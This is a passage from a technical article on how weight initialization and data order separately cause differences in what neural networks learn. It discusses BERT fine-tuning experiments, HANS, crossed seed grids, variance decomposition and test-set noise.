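# Data order and weight initialization as separate causes of differences in what neural networks learn

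## What a random seed controls, and how to tell which feature a network has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the function's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. Several parts of this process are random, so running the same training procedure twice on the same examples produces two different networks. The two usually score about the same on ordinary tests, but they can rely on different properties of their inputs and therefore disagree on unusual inputs. The random numbers come from a program called a generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the random seed. If each source of randomness has its own seed, a researcher can fix one source, vary another, and find out which of them made two networks differ.

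McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the same language model on the same set of sentence pairs. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test sentences. On a simple kind of sentence pair that is rare in the training data, the worst copy was wrong every time and the best was right about two times in three. Interpreting this result requires knowing what differed between the copies.

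### Training, and where chance enters it

Training software rarely shows a network all the examples at once. It shuffles them, cuts the shuffled list into small batches, and after each batch moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, B_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the current batch, $g$ for the gradient (the slope of the average error on that batch) and $\eta$ for the step size. One pass through the whole list is an epoch. The order matters because the gradient depends on the current weights. An example that comes late acts on weights that all the earlier batches have already moved, so two orders of the same examples do not add up to the same total movement.

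The initialization seed determines the network's random starting weights. The data-order seed determines the order of a given set of training examples, and therefore how they are grouped into batches.

Most language models are first pretrained on a large body of text, which teaches them general regularities, and then fine-tuned for a narrower task. *BERT* (2018) describes both stages for the model that McCoy, Min and Linzen used. For pretraining, its developers hid 15% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and trained the model to guess them. They then fine-tuned it on a set of standard language tasks, using batches of 32 examples and three epochs. On the largest task, with about 393,000 examples, each epoch took about 12,300 steps.

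Dropout adds a third source of chance. It removes a new random set of the network's internal features during each training pass so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. BERT's developers dropped 10% of the features. Developers now generally pretrain large language models without dropout, and Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that the models they pretrained without it did better. They still used it for fine-tuning, where the model sees each example more than once.

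Hardware also contributes some randomness. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates this implementation-level randomness from algorithmic randomness, which includes initialization, batch order and dropout. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. A machine that kept three significant digits would compute (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies with the chip. A "deterministic mode" makes a run repeatable on one machine, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same run can still give different results on another. They had to rewrite the basic arithmetic to train a language model whose every step other people can recompute bit for bit. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior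 in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), differences of this size are enough for two runs to produce meaningfully different models. The paper cites DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model with a fully deterministic training system.

What a seed controls depends on the study's code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the three runs per setting had different seeds but saw the data in the same order, because the seed controlled weight initialization and dropout but not shuffling. Donaghy and colleagues note that in conventional software, changing the number of processors that share the work changes the batches even when the seed stays the same. Other studies deliberately separate the sources of randomness. The pretraining runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) have one seed for initialization, another for data order, and no other randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the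 Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied initialization, batch order and dropout one at a time, with 100 networks for each.

### A new order of the same sample, and a new sample

The training sample is the finite set of examples drawn from a wider population, such as all the sentence pairs that annotators might have written. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) define a data order as one permutation of that set. Shuffling changes when each example arrives and which others share its batch, but it doesn't change the examples themselves. If 60 of 1,000 examples contradict some rule of thumb, the same 60 contradict it in every order.

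A fresh sample of 1,000 from the same population might easily contain 52 contradicting examples, or 68, which would make the rule of thumb look better or worse. A new sample can therefore change how useful a property appears to be. A data-order seed cannot do this as long as the network sees the whole set, but if training stops partway through the first epoch, a new shuffle also changes which examples the network has seen.

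### What is random at the start of fine-tuning

A network trained from scratch normally starts with nearly all its weights random. In fine-tuning, most of the starting weights come from an earlier run, and the fine-tuning method determines how many the initialization seed still sets.

The standard way to turn BERT into a classifier is to add one new layer, a matrix that converts the model's internal summary of the input into a score for each label. The software draws this matrix's weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, while every other weight starts at the same value in every run. Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on tasks with two labels, report that the matrix contains 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, or 0.0006%.

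LoRA, a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a pretrained matrix $W^*$ the model uses

$$W = W^* + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$, the adapter matrices, are thin (their shared inner dimension $r$ is often between 4 and 64, against a width of several thousand for $W^*$) and $\alpha$ is a constant. By default $A$ starts at random and $B$ at zero. The product $BA$ is then zero, and the model behaves at first exactly like the pretrained one, whatever the seed.

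The seed still affects the first step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to $W$. The gradient for $B$ is then $\frac{\alpha}{r} G A^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r} B^\top G$. Since $B$ is zero, the first step changes only $B$, by an amount that depends on the random $A$. This update can use only the few directions in the layer's input that $A$ selects. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay zero and the model would learn nothing. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) explain in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that one of the two therefore has to start with nonzero values. They compared the default with the reverse, a random $B$ and a zero $A$, and found that the default works better on average.

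In a third case, fine-tuning adds no new weights for an initialization seed to set. A model that predicts the next token of a text already has an output layer for that task, so it needs no new weights if fine-tuning adjusts all its existing ones on the same next-token error. Yang and Park (2026) fine-tune this way in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They load the pretrained weights, reset the optimizer (the routine that computes the weight updates) and change only the data order between fine-tuning runs. A "fine-tuning seed" in such an experiment controls only the data order. The random starting weights were set by the pretraining seed, which usually fixes both the initialization and the data order of the pretraining run.

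A null result for the initialization seed is therefore narrower for a BERT classifier, where the seed sets a few thousand weights, than for a network trained from scratch, where it sets nearly all of them.

### Features that agree on almost every example

A feature is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained their copies of BERT on natural language inference, which offers a clear example of two features that usually agree. The network reads a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, has 392,702 training examples.

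*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates the problem with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise entails the hypothesis, and a network can reach that answer by determining who paid whom. It can also use a shortcut called the word-overlap heuristic and answer "entailment" just because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still overlap completely, but the hypothesis no longer follows.

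A feature's predictive strength is how well it alone predicts the label, either in the whole population or in the training sample. The three researchers counted 2,158 examples in the MNLI training set that support the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so in this sample the heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. Sentence structure should predict the label better because it also gets the 261 exceptions right, but they make up only one in 1,500 training examples. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could learn to handle those as a special case without giving up the heuristic.

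Attending to sentence structure therefore helps only slightly more in training than relying on word overlap, which may well be easier to compute. When two features are almost equally useful overall, small chance differences can decide which one the network learns.

Accuracy on ordinary test data cannot show which of two nearly tied rules a network learned. If the rules give different answers on a fraction $d$ of the test examples, their accuracies can differ by at most $d$. MNLI's development set, the held-out examples that researchers use for testing, has 9,815 pairs. If exceptions to the heuristic are as rare there as in the training set, it contains six or seven of them. A network that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too little to notice.

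An out-of-distribution test avoids this problem by using inputs unlike the training data, chosen so that the rival features lead to different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built one for MNLI, called HANS, by generating 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. In half of the templates, the correct answer agrees with word overlap or with one of two narrower versions of it, and in the other half it does not. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, so guessing yields 50%. A network that follows the word-overlap heuristic scores near 100% on the first half and near 0% on the second. A score far below chance is more informative here than one near chance because it points to a particular wrong rule.

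Researchers can also look for the feature more directly, using methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Apicella and colleagues compared these scores between networks that had similar accuracy and had given the same answer, and found that the networks often appeared to base that answer on different parts of the input. They caution, however, that the scores do not establish how a network computes its answer. Tests like HANS avoid this problem because they use only the network's answers, but they can detect only the rival rules that their designers thought of.

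### One hundred copies of BERT

The original HANS study tested one fine-tuned BERT, which got none of the subject-object swaps right, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer visited the doctor". A single model could not show whether BERT generally learns word overlap when fine-tuned on MNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen later repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

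All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and 526 examples were mislabeled by all 100. On the subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The range was even wider, from 4% to 76%, on pairs in which a prepositional phrase separates the relevant nouns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also reports similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying out-of-distribution accuracy in later models.

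Even the best copy scored only 16 points above guessing on the swaps, and the average copy still relied heavily on word overlap, so the copies cannot be divided into those that had learned syntax and those that had not. The seed affected results on some constructions and had almost no effect on others, as one would expect if only some of them were near ties. For example, when the premise was in the passive voice and the hypothesis reversed the roles, no copy got more than 4% right. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training has many equally favourable end points, and that which one a network reaches is essentially arbitrary. This is a conjecture, since they measured the networks' behaviour and did not examine the end points.

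Each copy in their experiment had both a newly initialized classifier and a new data order, so the spread from 0% to 66% could come from either one or from particular combinations of the two. BERT's developers had also changed both together in their "random restarts". Separating the two causes requires pairing each initialization with each data order, as Dodge and colleagues did in 2020. The results form a grid, with a row for every initialization and a column for every order. A seed's main effect is the variation it causes on average over all values of the other seed. The interaction is the variation that depends on the particular pairing, and an experiment that always changes both seeds together cannot separate it from the main effects.

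## Varying the two seeds independently in fine-tuning

Researchers can also hold one seed fixed and vary the other, for example by training 25 networks that share a data order and then 25 that share an initialization. This takes 50 runs, while a crossed design, which pairs each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders, takes 625. However, only the crossed design shows whether an initialization that does well with one order also does well with the others.

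### A model of the grid

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the result of the run that pairs initialization $i$ with data order $j$. It could be an accuracy, or a 1 or 0 for which of two features the network learned. The standard model splits it into five parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the average over all pairings. The main effects $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the amounts by which initialization $i$ and order $j$ raise or lower the result on average, and the interaction $(ab)_{ij}$ is whatever this pairing adds to or takes from their sum. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the part that would change if someone ran the same pairing again, because of dropout or rounding, for example. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

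$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

Both main effects can be zero even when the two seeds together decide everything. Suppose that four runs of an inference model learn these features:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initialization 1** | sentence structure | word overlap |
| **Initialization 2** | word overlap | sentence structure |

If we code sentence structure as 1 and word overlap as 0, every row and every column averages ½. So all the $a_i$ and $b_j$ are zero, and the interaction, which is +½ on the diagonal and −½ off it, accounts for all the variance. The two seeds together determine which feature the network learned, but neither helps predict it alone.

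A researcher who used only order 1 would have seen the feature change with the initialization and concluded that initialization determines it. Another who used only initialization 1 would have concluded the same about data order. Both would have correctly described only one slice of the grid. In general, when the order is fixed and only the initialization varies, the variance is on average $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2 + \sigma_e^2$, so an "effect of initialization" measured this way includes the whole interaction. An "effect of data order" measured with the initialization fixed also includes it.

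The seed experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* give a rough example. Over five runs each, the final error of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the effects of the two seeds didn't interact, the two single-seed variances would add up to the variance with both seeds varied. Their sum is 1.6 times that variance, which is what would happen if both single-seed variances included the same interaction. Taken at face value, the interaction accounts for 63% of the variance, initialization for 23% and order for 14%. But a standard deviation from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these percentages mainly illustrate the calculation.

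A single slice, with all other random choices fixed at one setting, can also be unrepresentative. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, give an example from in-context learning, where a model reads a few labelled examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. They had the language model Flan-T5 classify the sentiment of film reviews and varied the order of the examples in the prompt. The score had a standard deviation of 3.0 points in a single slice, but 0.9 when averaged over many settings of the other random choices. Varying everything at once gave 2.2, so the single slice made order appear to cause more variation than all the random choices together.

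Some researchers end up with a single slice by accident. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, all three seeds shared one data order. An appendix gives the fix, which is one line of code that resets every random generator just before training begins. The paper describes its standard deviations, which were between 0.001 and 0.011 on the accuracy benchmarks, as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. Under the model above, this is true on average over orders, but a particular order can show more variation than the whole grid, as in the Flan-T5 case. Three runs are too few to tell whether this order does.

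A full grid with one run per cell also can't separate the interaction between the two seeds from noise. Subtracting the row and column effects from a cell leaves the sum of the two, $(ab)_{ij} + e_{ij}$, which can be split only by repeating at least some of the cells. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) crosses the training seeds of game-playing agents with the maps on which they play, and evaluates the same weights on the same map several times. The differences between these repeats measure the noise, so the rest can be attributed to agents from certain seeds doing better on certain maps. Yang and Park crossed ten pretraining initializations with ten pretraining orders and interpreted near-zero correlations as an interaction, but their grid has one run per cell, as does the largest grid for fine-tuning.

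### A grid of 2,100 fine-tuning runs

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In MRPC the model decides whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing, in RTE whether one sentence entails another, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They crossed 25 initializations with 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, for 625 runs per task, and 15 with 15 on SST, for 225 runs. Every run lasted three epochs and used the same settings, including batches of 16 examples and 10% dropout.

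The scores varied widely. On the three small tasks some runs diverged, meaning they scored about the same as a model that always gives the most common label. On MRPC and RTE the scores therefore formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned the task and one of runs that had not. The best RTE run reached 77.3% accuracy, 7 points above the best published result for the same model, though only the seeds had changed.

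For each initialization, Dodge and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all the data orders paired with it, and averaged the results. They did the same for each data order, across initializations. The table gives these averages in percentage points, except for CoLA, where the unit is one hundredth of a correlation score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

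| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,700 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| Validation examples | 409 | 277 | 1,043 | 873 |
| Standard deviation, all runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Average with initialization fixed | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Average with order fixed | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| Main effect of initialization, at most about | 10% | 9% | 21% | 0% |
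| Main effect of order, at most about | 6% | 6% | 12% | 27% |

They concluded that initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variance, but this does not mean that each accounts for about half of it. The standard deviations measure the spread that remains when one seed is fixed, and on the small tasks nearly all of it remains. On MRPC, for example, fixing the initialization reduces the spread only from 6.1 to 5.8 points.

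The last two rows of the table are not in the paper. They follow from its rounded figures and the variance model. If $s$ is the average standard deviation with a seed fixed and $s_{\text{total}}$ the standard deviation over all runs, then the main effect of that seed accounts for about

$$1 - \left(\frac{s}{s_{\text{total}}}\right)^2$$

of the variance. On MRPC and RTE the two main effects together come to at most about 16% and 14%. On CoLA the maximum is about a third. At least two thirds of the variance in every task, and about 85% in two of them, therefore lies in the remainder, which combines the interaction with noise that a rerun would change. "Comparable" meant two small main effects beside a large remainder.

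The shares are upper estimates mainly because the square of an average standard deviation is smaller than the average of the squares. Rare failures widen this gap by making the standard deviations more unequal. On CoLA, if one of 25 runs scores 0 and the others about 0.6, the standard deviation is 12 points, whereas it might be 2 if all 25 succeed. The CoLA shares are therefore probably too high. A smaller uncertainty, of about four points, arises because an average over 25 runs varies somewhat by luck even if the seed has no effect, and some formulas for the standard deviation do not correct for this. Rounding also matters on SST, where the order's share could be anywhere from 21% to 32% and the initialization's as high as 7%.

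### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether the best initialization differed from the worst, and did the same for data orders. All eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level. But they picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which alone produces small p-values. If 25 initializations were all equally good, the highest and lowest row averages would still differ by nearly four standard errors of a single average, and a test of just those two would typically give a p-value of about 0.008. With 15 seeds, the p-value would be about 0.02.

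By this standard, three of the eight results stand out: initialization on MRPC (0.000002) and RTE (0.0003), and order on SST (0.000013). The other five lie between 0.003 and 0.033, roughly what selection alone would produce. One of these is initialization on CoLA, which is another sign that its 21% share is too high. The evidence therefore supports a real but small main effect of initialization on two small datasets and a real main effect of order on the large one. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the pattern reverses because a larger dataset has more examples to order and takes more training steps, which can move the weights further from their initial values.

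Initialization seed 12 did well on all four tasks, ranking first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. Its rankings can be compared across tasks because all four classifiers have the same shape, so the seed produced the same starting matrix each time. If the rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, the chance that at least one seed would place in the top two on the three small tasks (CoLA, RTE and MRPC) and in the top three on SST would be about 0.15%, although nobody had chosen these thresholds in advance. Failed runs dominate the averages on the small tasks, so a "good" initialization there may be one that rarely fails.

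Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, looked for a universally good seed by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds. No seed was consistently better than the others. However, each seed controlled both initialization and data order. The same seed produces a different order for each dataset, which could easily have hidden an advantage of the starting weights.

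Pecher and colleagues provide separate evidence that the remainder is large, from 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each source of randomness. For data order, they measured the standard deviation of results across ten orders with everything else fixed, then averaged it over 100 settings of the other sources. They also averaged the results within each setting, subtracted the standard deviation of those 100 averages from the first figure, and divided the difference by the overall standard deviation. A score above zero means that changing the order moves individual results more than changing everything else moves the averages. For BERT on SST, with only 1,000 labelled examples, order scored 0.45 and initialization 0.33.

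If all sources acted separately, at most one could score above zero, because two sources cannot each contribute more variation than the other. Both scores can be positive only because the variation within a fixed setting includes the interaction and any residual noise. Pecher and colleagues controlled dropout and hardware randomness as far as they could, so interaction is a more likely explanation than noise. On DBpedia, a task with 14 labels instead of two, the scores fell to −0.55 for order and −0.50 for initialization. Across all their fine-tuning tasks, the choice of training examples mattered more than either seed.

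These grids record only performance on ordinary data, so they don't show which features the networks learned. A run that fails to train, for example, produces a large difference in accuracy even though the network has learned no interesting feature.

### Why some BERT runs fail

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, attributed such failures to the training procedure, whereas earlier work had attributed them to small datasets. To test this, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, almost none failed, so the extra failures came from training for fewer steps.

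In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers nearly vanished, so those layers stopped changing. A successful run also had small gradients at first, but they began to grow after about 70 steps and were almost a hundred times as large as in the failed run by the end. The training error of failed runs stayed at the level of guessing. Mosbach and colleagues mapped the error around the pretrained weights and found that failed and successful runs had ended in different valleys with a ridge between them.

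They traced much of the problem to a detail of Adam, the optimizer that BERT's developers used. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. The original version of Adam corrects for this by multiplying the step size at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how slowly the averages change. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. BERT's developers had left the correction out, which made these early steps three to six times as large. A three-epoch run on RTE has fewer than 500 steps, and the factor is still only 0.61 at the end, so the omission affects the whole run.

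Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points on CoLA and from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC. On RTE it fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, but the average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The earlier standard deviation on RTE was moderate because most runs had failed and so had similar scores. The remaining differences were between runs that fitted the training data almost equally well.

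This changes how to interpret the grids for small datasets. Much of the variance there probably reflects which pairings made training fail, and failure can create an interaction even if the two seeds act separately. Suppose a bad initialization and a bad order each push a run toward failure, but the run fails only when both are bad. Three cells of a 2×2 grid then have the same good score, and the fourth has a poor one. Interaction accounts for a third of the variance in accuracy, even though the two pushes simply add. A large interaction in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that particular initializations and orders combine in a more complicated way.

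### Variation that comes from the test set

Even runs that all train successfully will differ in test accuracy, partly because the test set is finite. Suppose every run would get 90% right on unlimited new examples, but they make mistakes on different ones. On a test set of a few hundred examples, some runs will score 88% and others 92%. Repeating the runs cannot remove this noise from the grid. If training is deterministic, a repeated run makes the same mistakes on the same examples, and the noise appears as an effect of the seeds.

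Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, derived a way to subtract it. Let $e_k(h)$ be 1 if run $h$ gets test example $k$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate on $n$ examples is the average of these values, so its variance between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Var}_h(e_k) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k \neq l}\mathrm{Cov}_h(e_k, e_l).$$

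The first sum is positive whenever runs disagree about individual examples. The second is positive only if mistakes tend to occur together, so that a run which gets one example wrong is more likely to get others wrong too. A run that is really worse than the rest shows exactly this pattern. Jordan's estimate of the true variance keeps the second part and rescales it slightly:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Var}_h(e_k)\right).$$

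This equals the average covariance over all pairs of different test examples. Its average over possible test sets is the variance the runs would show with unlimited test data.

Jordan applied it to 60,000 training runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures. The luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. Independent mistakes alone would have produced 0.145. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.033. A simpler check led to the same conclusion. Jordan split the test pictures into two halves and selected the best quarter of the runs on one half, and these were only 0.02 points above average on the other. (Jordan also found that varying any single source of randomness gave fully trained networks nearly the whole spread.)

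Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. The standard deviation of test-set performance was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With test-set noise removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the apparent seed effect in BERT-base was therefore noise, and the best 15% of seeds on the validation set gained only 0.09 points on the test set. In BERT-large, nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the trained models. Choosing the best of many seeds, as Dodge and colleagues did, can therefore find a better BERT-large, but with BERT-base it mostly overfits the validation set.

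Error bars on a single model's score are usually based on test-set noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that, for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, the variation between training runs is roughly twice as large as this noise. A single seed set both the random adapter matrix and the data order in those runs, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### Equal scores, different answers

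Runs with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual inputs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points over five seeds, but any two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same, the standard deviation was 0.07 points and the disagreement was 4%. Their figure for MRPC, which they emphasize, must be an error. They report that two runs gave the same correct answer only 52% of the time, but two runs that are each right on 90% of the examples, as theirs were, are both right on at least 80%.

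Their results allow a check of Jordan's argument on a newer model. In a task with two labels, an example that a fraction $q$ of runs gets wrong contributes $q(1-q)$ to the first sum in the variance formula, and two random runs disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If $D$ is the average rate of disagreement, independent mistakes should therefore produce a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}.$$

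On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, RoBERTa runs disagreed on 3.16% of about 5,460 examples. The formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.17 points, and the observed value was 0.16. Five seeds are too few to be sure, but the spread is about what we would expect if all five models were equally good.

The disagreement rate for RTE after the repair by Mosbach and colleagues is unknown. Jordan shows that it equals the error rate if the runs are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the pictures that 30% of runs call a cat are cats. Under that assumption, with an error rate of a third and 278 examples, the formula gives 2.4 points, close to the 2.7 that remained. This estimate is probably too high, because fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share many mistakes. On SST, the same assumption gives about 0.5 points for a 5% error rate,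 nearly twice what Dodge and colleagues observed. Still, a good part of the seed variation on RTE may come from the small number of validation examples.

Runs can have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data even when they learn different features. If half of all runs learned word overlap and half learned sentence structure, and exceptions were as rare as in MNLI, the true standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.03 points, as small as the one Jordan estimated for CIFAR-10.

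On HANS, by contrast, independent mistakes could have produced a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points between the 100 BERT copies on subject-object swaps, but the actual figure was 17. Almost all the variation must come from mistakes that occur together, so a copy that handles one swap correctly tends to handle others correctly too. One would expect this if the copies differ in how much they rely on a rule.

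### Larger differences on unfamiliar inputs

Jordan found the same contrast with photographs. He trained 1,000 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy on five test sets.

| Test set | True standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071 |
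| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three test sets differ markedly from the training photographs. The runs were almost equally accurate on the task they were trained for, but differed more on these unfamiliar test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, a group of 50 runs will on average contain two whose true accuracies differ by more than a percentage point.

A copy that did well on one unfamiliar test set did not generally do well on the others. Accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were unrelated. The only clear correlation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where accuracy on one accounted for 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. Jordan notes that both contain many sketch-like images. The copies therefore seem to differ more in specific abilities, such as recognizing an object from its outlines, than in general robustness.

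A simple model offers a reason for the larger variance. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analysed logistic regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the inputs. For an example with inputs $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$, the gradient of the error is

$$(p - y)\,x,$$

a multiple of the example itself. Every training step therefore moves the weights only in directions that occur in the training data. If some input is zero in all the training examples, its weight never changes. It keeps its random starting value, which makes no difference until a test example arrives in which that input is not zero.

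In this model, the initialization affects predictions only for inputs that go beyond the directions found in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish such cases from milder shifts. The starting weights do not matter if animals usually appear outdoors in the training photographs and appear indoors more often in the test, as long as both settings occur in training. They may matter if all the training photographs show daytime and the test shows night. Data order has no effect in directions absent from the training data. In the other directions, the problem has a single best solution as long as that solution is finite, and training reaches it with any data order if it continues long enough. Under these conditions, the variation on unfamiliar inputs is purely a main effect of initialization.

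Jordan regards the ImageNet figures as evidence that the same explanation holds for neural networks. The figures match the explanation's prediction that variance rises on unfamiliar inputs. But initialization, data order and random image cropping all changed from run to run, so the experiment does not show that initialization caused the rise.

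## How starting weights favour one feature over another

In logistic regression, the starting weights affect only predictions for inputs that vary in ways the training data does not. In a network with two or more layers, they can also affect which features in the training data the network uses. The output of such a network depends on products of weights from successive layers, so the network learns a feature faster if it already responds to that feature. A small difference in its initial responses to two features can then determine which one removes the error first.

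### A race between two features

Suppose a feature reaches the output through one hidden unit with incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, so that the network uses it with strength $a = uv$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. If the two weights are equal, each therefore grows in proportion to its own size. As long as feature $i$ is too weak to reduce the error noticeably, its strength at time $t$ is

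$$a_i(t) = a_i(0)\,e^{s_i t}.$$

The training signal $s_i$ depends on the step size and on how well the feature predicts the remaining error. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives how a feature's strength changes over training in networks without nonlinear functions between their layers. The strength stays near zero for a long time, then rises steeply and levels off.

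In these linear networks each feature explains a separate part of the error, so the network eventually learns them all. Two features that predict the same labels compete for the same error. Let $A$ be the strength at which either feature alone removes most of it. Feature $i$ reaches this level after a time

$$T_i = \frac{1}{s_i}\ln\frac{A}{a_i(0)},$$

and the other feature then has little error left to learn from. Feature 1 gets there first if

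$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} > \frac{\ln\left(A/a_1(0)\right)}{\ln\left(A/a_2(0)\right)}.$$

For example, let $A = 1$, $a_1(0) = 0.001$ and $a_2(0) = 0.002$. The right-hand side is then 6.91/6.21, or about 1.11. Feature 1 needs a signal about 11% stronger to make up for starting at half the strength.

The log head start of feature 1 is

$$L_0 = \ln\frac{a_1(0)}{a_2(0)},$$

which is −0.69 in the example. While both features are weak, the logarithm of their ratio is $L_0 + (s_1 - s_2)t$. The head start contributes a fixed amount, and the difference in signal adds up over time. The winning condition can also be written as

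$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} > 1 - \frac{L_0}{\ln\left(A/a_2(0)\right)}.$$

If both features started a thousand times weaker, feature 1 would need a signal only 5% stronger, because both would have longer to grow. Smaller starting weights therefore make the initialization seed less important in this model, provided the ratio between the features' starting strengths stays the same.

### What the simple model leaves out

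A network may still use the weaker feature. With equal signals, the ratio between the two features' strengths stays constant, so a feature that starts half as strong as the other also ends half as strong. If their contributions add up and training stops when the sum is 1, the final strengths are 1/3 and 2/3. When the starting strengths are close, the network in this model learns a mixture of both features. One feature can exclude the other almost completely only if the strengths grow faster than exponentially.

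Depth can cause starting weights to favour one feature over another. In a chain of $n$ equal weights, the strength $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $a^{2-2/n}$. The exponent is 1 for two layers, which gives exponential growth, and 4/3 for three. Some nonlinear functions have the same effect.

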